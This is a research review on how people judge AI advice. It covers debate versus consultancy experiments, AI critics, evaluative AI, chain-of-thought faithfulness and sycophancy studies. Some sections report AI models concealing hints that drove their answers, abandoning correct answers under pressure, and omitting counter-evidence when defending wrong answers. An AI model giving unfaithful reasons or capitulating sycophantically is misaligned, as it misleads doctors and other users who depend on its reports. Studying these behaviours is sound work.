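Given these probabilities, a judge who hears a debate reaches the right answer 67% of the time. A judge who hears a single consultant reaches it only 57% of the time if the consultant is right half the time, but 75% of the time if the consultant is right 90% of the time. In a debate, the persuasiveness that both sides share cancels out, leaving only the advantage of arguing for the truth. But when researchers assign the sides, the judge never learns which answer the AI would have given, which is useful information if the AI is usually right.

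In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when the consultants were wrong. In another 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and tried many kinds of task. Debate generally led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, but when judges could see all the relevant information, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than on their own. Some of the gains in Khan's experiment therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

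### Debates with people who hold strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 Americans. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. All of them judged whether claims were true or false, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

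In each session, a participant answered first, then spent three rounds questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then answered again. This took about 11 minutes. The AIs could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the participants had to rely on what the AIs told them. There were 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

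| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultants misled them more. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 40% of the time and sceptics 61%. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the larger benefit for mainstream judges, but a direct test of whether judges' beliefs changed debate's advantage was not significant (p = 0.13).

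Most of debate's overall lead depends on how often the consultant was wrong. The published counts imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have scored 70%, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored 79%.

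The study can't show complementarity either, because Rahman and colleagues compared people's decisions after a debate with their first answers and with decisions after consultancy, but not with GPT-4o's own answers. Debate would have produced complementarity only if GPT-4o, when simply asked, was right on fewer than about 70% of the claims. When GPT-4o judged the debates, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people. It was right 78.5% of the time when the researchers had it play the part of real participants, with their ages, politics and beliefs, and gave the debaters the same information. People's final decisions were therefore no more accurate than GPT-4o's.

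Practice and selection may also account for some of debate's lead. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. However, the judges' first answers were only 2 points more accurate in the debate sessions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one question. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology after different kinds of debate or consultancy. About half began with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. They then chose between two more specific claims, for example that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, or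 that it only supported exploratory research.

Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, so chance could explain the 9-point difference in their final scores.

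People still did far worse than an AI working alone. Carro and colleagues gave the same set of claims to five models that were less capable than the debaters. Before reading any debate, these models were right 84% to 93% of the time. Groups of people who read a debate and then voted, with confident votes given more weight, were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate did not make them more accurate. On questions like these, debate can correct people's mistakes and still leave them much less accurate than if they had accepted an AI's answer.

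### Both arguments from an AI that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to ordinary use. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

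Everyone first answered alone and then questioned the model freely, spending about seven minutes on each question. Before this conversation, half read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The experiment compares open consultancy with and without a very short debate beforehand.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
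| Model alone | 75% |

The 4-point difference between the two assisted groups could be due to chance. Together, they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the model. People who had not read the arguments also did significantly worse than the model, while those who had read them did not. As in most of the clinical trials, people did better with the AI than without it, but not better than the AI alone.

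When the model was wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than those who did not (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The arguments seem to have made people less willing to follow the model. Someone who began undecided would typically have ended up 74% confident in the model's answer with the arguments, compared with 83% without them.

Relying less on the model helps when it is wrong but hurts when it is right, and three quarters of its answers were right. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and so move much more towards the right ones. They found no significant sign of this (p = 0.48), though with only one wrong answer per participant, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. But the arguments made people's probabilities less accurate overall.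 The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.376 instead of 0.329.

People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but their overall accuracy of 71% means they gave a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right. Not all of the 72 successes came from good judgment. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong beforehand. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, which is the kind of checking Berman hopes for.

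In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This may be partly because people talk for longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. With this strategy, people and models can do better together than either would alone without anyone assessing an argument, as long as the people know things that the model doesn't. It will work less often as models learn more.

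### What a single critic adds

A full debate may be unnecessary if a second AI can check the first one's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges. One AI, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic using the same model then said whether it agreed and why. The critic was free to agree, so neither had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A weaker model read the exchange and judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions with only the proposer's defence, a setup called open consultancy.

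The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see each problem in full. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. For each of the two categories, F1 is

2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed cases),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 89% for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 44%. The measure therefore penalises a judge that agrees with everything.

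The last two columns of this table show how often the judge checked the solution for itself, among the cases it judged correctly.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
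| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail. In one test, two independent proposers defending their answers did not substitute for a critic, so the benefit did not come simply from more computation or text.

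In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own once it had a critic. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis about why pairings succeed, because they had only five pairings.

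The critic's first message provided almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. If the same were true of people, a hospital could have a second AI criticise the first one's diagnosis just once and avoid most of the time Ma's participants spent deliberating.

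A short debate may not help a busy doctor. An AI judge can work through a program line by line for every case, but a doctor with a full waiting room doesn't have time to do the equivalent. A doctor who can't check the arguments has no good way to choose between two AIs that disagree. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. The debates by Rahman and colleagues did help, but they had three rounds, in which the judges could ask questions, and the study had no shorter version for comparison.

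Other research does suggest that people can use an AI critic. AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders et al., 2022) and computer code (McAleese et al., 2024), although the critics sometimes reported flaws that weren't there. A critic is also likely to meet the first of the two conditions with most human judges, because current models are often more accurate than people without specialist knowledge.

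But meeting that condition creates another problem for complementarity. In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge roughly matched the critic but did not beat it. Anyone who wanted only an accurate verdict could have used the critic's. Accuracy would justify giving a human judge the final decision only if the human knew something that neither AI knew, or caught errors that the critic missed.

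### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option, usually without giving its own answer. He compares two hypothetical friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what the other person is considering and points out the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

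Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that the usual explanations don't give people the information they need. A doctor wants to explain the patient's symptoms, but an explanation of an AI's diagnosis describes why the AI produced it. If the doctor disagrees, the AI provides little information about the alternatives. An evaluative system would let the doctor ask about any disease under consideration, including ones the AI rates as unlikely. Miller intends this for decisions that are important, and infrequent enough that people have time to explore the options.

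The drawback is that the doctor doesn't learn what the AI thinks. If the AI is right much more often than the doctor, its answer may be more useful than the evidence. Experiments so far have found mixed results on whether withholding the answer helps.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it did. They asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, based on six features such as age and location. The system used a measure called *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*, this is

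log [P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*)].

For example, if 60% of high-priced houses are very well built but only 20% of the others are, being very well built has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If only 10% of high-priced houses are very old but 40% of the others are, being very old has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. For a house that is both, the weights add up to about −0.3, slightly against a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent within each price group.

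One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
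| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose another answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices agreed with the AI 76% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of 22 points before rounding. For people who saw a recommendation, the difference was only 8 points. The people who saw evidence were considerably better at telling when the AI was right, and they took no extra time.

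However, the researchers chose houses on which the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 80% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, those who saw a recommendation would have been right at most 71% of the time, and those who saw all the evidence at most 70%. (These are upper limits because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose the other wrong one.) Both groups would have done worse than the AI alone. The experiment also had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the evidence helped people do better than they would have alone.

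Balanced evidence can also mislead people. One house had a high price, but all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium. Showing both sides doesn't help when the model weighs the evidence wrongly, unless the reviewer knows enough about houses to notice the error.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from arguments on both sides. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany each judged four people. For each person, they saw twenty facts, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Participants were paid more for better estimates. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people used in the experiment.

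| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI. It had the worst average score, not much better than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so the experiment shows that a large benefit is unlikely, but not that evaluative AI does harm. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence on every decision, although it took just two clicks. In all the groups with AI help, including this one, which saw no recommendation, participants mentioned fewer facts about the person when they described how they had decided than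 unaided participants did.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Le and colleagues always showed the evidence, and their participants had only six features to consider. Their AI was also wrong twice as often, so people had more to gain by not following it.

A third experiment found a difference in how people decided, but not in how accurately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether some of the words shared a given theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants worked alone, with one of three kinds of recommendation, or with tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in all five groups.

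Benk and Miller then separated two parts of each person's performance. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*),

criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity measures how well someone tells real themes from false ones, and the criterion measures how much evidence they require before accepting a theme as real. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 2% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of about 1. Someone who accepts 69% and 7% also has a sensitivity of about 2, but a criterion of about 0.5.

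The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity. All three kinds of recommendation lowered people's criterion, so they said yes on weaker evidence. People given evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to that of people working alone, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift.

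Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and worry about it in areas such as criminal investigation, where a lower standard of evidence could mean more false accusations. Their concern is reasonable there, but a lower criterion isn't always worse. Unaided participants were very cautious, with an average criterion of about 1.2, so they missed many real themes. The same shift might be welcome in cancer screening, where missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering another test.

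Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want to combine evaluative AI with the editable graphs of arguments that Vasileiou and colleagues propose, so that a doctor could correct the evidence and see how this affected every option. In their illustration, symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics each score 0.40, and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. Yin and colleagues say that this ranking is not a final decision, but they have not tested how people respond to it. When one option scores clearly higher than the rest, a busy doctor may treat the ranking as a recommendation, which is what Miller wanted to avoid.

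## Are the stated reasons the real ones, and does the AI stand by them?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis can ask for its reasons, object to one and see how it responds. How much the doctor learns depends partly on whether the reasons are *faithful*, meaning that the AI's answer depended on them. It also depends on whether the AI gives way to good objections more often than to bad ones. Berman's method guarantees faithful reasons from a linear model, but a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

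### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't tell directly why a language model gave an answer, so they test whether its stated reasons are faithful by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

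*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models admit to using hints about the answer to a question. It studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. Some hints were right and others were deliberately wrong. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions, where readers have more need of honest reasons.

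Models like these produce a long stretch of "thinking" and a shorter answer, and many users read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced one of twelve open-weight models. The thinking mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only 33%. These figures come from a keyword search, so they include cases where the model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. *Lie to Me* (2026) is stricter, counting a mention only if the reasoning relies on the hint to reach the answer.

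All thirty models that researchers tested in 2026, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. They followed right hints more often, and they were more likely to mention a hint when it was wrong, which is when a reader most needs the warning. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most and rarely mentioned them. For many of the newest models, outsiders can see only a summary of the thinking, so these results aren't directly comparable with earlier results.

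Training can make models more likely to disclose hints. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which two models each abandon a right answer for a wrong one that a hint suggested. The model trained with an older method doesn't mention the hint. In one example, the model trained with the new method works out the right answer, notes that the information attached to the question suggests a different answer, and then gives that wrong answer. A reader can therefore see what went wrong and recover the right answer from the text.

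### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

Some reasons support a claim no matter how the AI reached it. A sound proof establishes a theorem even if the AI guessed the theorem before looking for a proof. If a clinical guideline really recommends a drug for the patient's condition, that is a reason to prescribe the drug, whatever led the AI to suggest it. The doctor can look up the passage without knowing how the AI works.

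"In my judgement this scan looks malignant" is different because it gives the doctor nothing to check. It is useful only if the AI has a good record of judging scans and reached this answer the same way. If the AI instead answered "malignant" because the referral letter mentioned suspected cancer, its record with scans is irrelevant, and a doctor who has also read the letter will count the same evidence twice.

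Many of the reasons an AI gives can be only partly checked. It might list three true facts in favour of a diagnosis. The doctor can check each one, but can't tell from the list whether the AI left out facts that pointed to another disease. A faithful account would include any facts that counted against the diagnosis. Language models left out such facts when researchers had them defend answers known to be wrong. The less conclusive an argument is, the more the reader has to trust that the AI selected its facts fairly.

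Faithfulness also determines whether an objection to the AI's stated reason counts against its conclusion. Suppose the AI cites a shadow on an X-ray as its reason for diagnosing a fracture, and the doctor recognises the shadow as a flaw in the image. This undermines the diagnosis only if the AI really based it on the shadow.

Sometimes the reviewer needs to know the real reason. In the hiring example, Herbert could easily check a good independent argument for rejecting April and still not know whether the system had discriminated against her.

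### Why giving way has to be selective

The AI is right on 22 of the 34 disputed X-rays, and the doctor is right on the other 12. Suppose the doctor objects every time and accepts whatever the AI concludes after hearing the objection.

| How the AI responds | Gives way when right (of 22) | Gives way when wrong (of 12) | Disputes settled correctly | Pair's total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0 | 0 | 22 | 80 |
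| Always gives way | 22 | 12 | 12 | 70 |
| Gives way half the time | 11 | 6 | 17 | 75 |
| Gives way selectively | 2 | 9 | 29 | 87 |

If an AI gives way half the time, whether it is right or wrong, the doctor learns nothing from seeing it give way. It withdraws 17 answers, of which 11, or 65%, were right, the same share as among all its answers in these disputes. The selective AI withdraws 11 answers, 9 of them wrong, and defends 23, 20 of them right, so the doctor learns something whether it withdraws an answer or defends it.

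In general, when an AI gives way, the odds that it had been right are

odds before the objection × (how often it gives way when right ÷ how often it gives way when wrong).

If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models answer questions and then showed them the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, abandoned 95.5% of its right answers. When all six gave the right answer, it corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones. Its agreement with a unanimous group is therefore almost no evidence that the group is right. On average, the four models were easier to mislead than to correct. They abandoned 16% of their right answers when the group was divided and 63% when it was unanimously wrong. The share of wrong answers they corrected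 rose less, from 33% with a divided group to 52% with a unanimously right one. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether seven widely used assistants accepted right suggestions and resisted wrong ones. Willingness to change an answer did not by itself make an assistant good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

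### Challenging right and wrong answers

Early tests often counted how many answers a model changed, or how many right ones it gave up. Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Researchers took such changes as a sign of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, challenged models on mathematical and medical questions, with objections ranging from plain contradiction to a made-up citation. It reported an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but *PARROT* (2025) notes that most of the changes were from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval for including these corrections in the total. By that measure, a model that corrected all its mistakes would seem more sycophantic than one that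 never changed an answer.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted the two kinds of change separately. They gave four models 200 math and reasoning problems and replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". Neither reply contained any information about the problem. This table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of right answers each model lost and the share of wrong answers it corrected.

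| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": lost | "You are wrong!": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Gemini changed its answers fairly selectively, but Claude's changes were not selective when the user flatly contradicted it. Claude gave up 93 right answers and had only 69 wrong ones to give up, so more than half of the answers it gave up were right. The exact proportion is unknown because the counts leave out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. Saadat and Nemzer didn't test how often the answers would have changed if they had simply asked again, so some of the changes may be random.

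These losses may occur partly because models give criticism too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), advice against a model's answer lowered its confidence more than advice in favour raised it.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out when challenging every answer improves accuracy. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it loses, accuracy changes by

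(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). A more accurate model has more right answers to lose to a careless challenge. For Gemini under "You are wrong!", the threshold is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.08), or about 81%. Its initial accuracy was 84.5%, so it ended up slightly less accurate even though it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and lost only 8% of its right ones.

Lee also found that small models need enough tokens to reason through a challenge. When Qwen3-4B had to reply in at most 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and lost 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and lost 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

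Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found something similar in larger models. They replayed the same exchanges with and without the user's objection to separate the objection's effect from random changes. On arithmetic problems, when the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 points more often than its right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave up its right answers 16 points more often than its wrong ones. So when Haiku backed down, that was a slight sign that it had been right.

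The two models differed in whether they redid the work. Without an objection, Sonnet wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies. With most of the politely worded objections, it did so in 70% to 91%, and at least 85% of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku often changed its answer without recalculating. When it showed no calculations in reply to the confident user, it switched 98% of the time. On problems like these, a user can therefore check whether the AI recalculated before deciding how much weight to give its new answer.

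Writing out an argument can also make an AI less likely to change its answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's own answers with texts they had prepared. When the text gave a full, correct derivation, pressure made Sonnet only 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to abandon the right answer, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave only the result. A derivation with one faulty step also made Sonnet less likely to give up a wrong answer when users disputed it without proposing another. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivation much more often than it abandoned the correct one (57% and 38% of its replies to two such objections, compared with 6% and 4%). But the benefit of a correct derivation was not clear on a new set of problems.

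Reconsidering works less well for facts. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested small open models on short factual questions and found that telling them "I think that's wrong" could lead them to abandon right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. Tran then tried other approaches on 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking several more times corrected two answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but models also tended to adopt wrong answers that the user supplied.

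This is probably because an AI can redo a calculation but can't recall a fact it never learned. This limits what a user can gain by arguing about facts, because if the AI corrects itself only when the user already knows the answer, the user would have been right without it.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Training a model to resist pressure may also make it ignore good objections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured these effects separately in four small models. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with relevant evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 33 percentage points fewer of its right answers after it was trained to resist pressure, but it also corrected about 50 points fewer of its wrong answers after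 seeing the evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

Even before this training, the models corrected fewer of their wrong answers when evidence was presented as a person's opinion rather than as a document. The share they corrected was 7 to 15 points lower when the same evidence began with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". This is a drawback when a doctor's main contribution is information that isn't in the notes.

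Models may also judge evidence poorly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave sources with impossible statistics about as much credit as sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. A user might therefore persuade them as easily with a bad argument that looks scientific as with a good one.

The developers' own standards emphasise firmness. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests.

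Anthropic applied a similar standard when it studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it checked, among other things, whether Claude would "maintain positions when challenged". It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The criterion makes sense for personal advice, which often has no right answer to check against, but it would be incomplete for a diagnosis, because an AI that kept defending its mistakes would also meet it.

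### How an agreeable AI affects people's decisions

The tests so far show how models behave when someone challenges them, but not whether people then make better decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann studied this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) with 1,510 Americans, who each made 10 of 30 possible decisions, such as working out a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes. In half of the chats, the chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in their initial leaning.

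Even without those instructions, the chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who chatted with it were more accurate on the tasks that had a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.05). Across all the tasks, people who had leaned in opposite directions also ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

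The chatbot seems to have helped because it gave people useful information along with the agreement. People's views converged more when it raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chat. The gain in accuracy is small and counts as augmentation.

An agreeable AI could do more harm when people need to find out that they are wrong. In a classic psychological task, people test examples to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers" may test only even numbers and never find out that the real rule is broader. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a task of this kind, with AI feedback that confirmed their guess, went against it, or came from an unmodified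 GPT model. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

There is little evidence on whether an AI built to disagree makes people more accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version were less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, but the experiment had no right answers, so it couldn't measure accuracy. Both versions were also biased, because each gave the same verdict whatever the person had done. Byun and Wilder's contrarian prompt slightly improved the accuracy of combined forecasts, but a formula combined them and nobody had to respond to the AI's objections.

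### How sure the AI sounds

Instead of arguing, a doctor could ask the AI how confident it is. Saadat and Nemzer had each model rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, and they concluded that its confidence generally matched its accuracy.

The score doesn't support that conclusion. Gemini had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by answering "100" every time. Its high score reflects how often it was right, not whether its confidence could help anyone spot its mistakes. GPT-5.2 would have scored 6,600 by always answering "100" but scored 8,543, so it must have been less confident on average when it was wrong. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 7,876 but would have scored 6,200 by always answering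 "100".

These two models gave up the largest number of correct answers under pressure. Their confidence ratings contained some information about which answers were correct, even though their reactions to the user's challenges often didn't. A doctor using such a model might learn more by asking for a confidence rating than by saying "You are wrong!".

Other evidence suggests caution about these numbers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites research showing that the confidence models state is only loosely related to their accuracy and is usually too high. Stated confidence can also change during a conversation. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B became less confident as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved. A doctor who questions such a model at length may see its confidence fall even though its answers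 are no less accurate.

People also have to interpret what the AI tells them. Models and people attach different levels of certainty to phrases such as "very likely", according to *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on models that sound surer than they should. A percentage avoids the ambiguity, but the doctor still needs to know how often the AI is right when it claims to be 90% sure.

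## What a human reviewer needs in order to check machine reasons

A doctor who doesn't know how far to trust an AI's stated confidence can check its reasons instead. Some reasons are much easier to check than others. If the AI diagnoses a fracture and marks the place on the X-ray, the doctor can look there and see whether the bone is broken. If it reports no fracture, the doctor has no single place to look and has to read the whole image again. The doctor also needs something to check the reasons against, and enough motivation to do so.

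### Checking has to be easier than deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing effort against benefit. A reviewer can work out the answer alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort, so people will check only if being right matters enough to justify the work.

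On this account, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as the task itself. In one earlier experiment, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal with help from an AI that broke the meal down into ingredients. Estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up was no easier than estimating the total.

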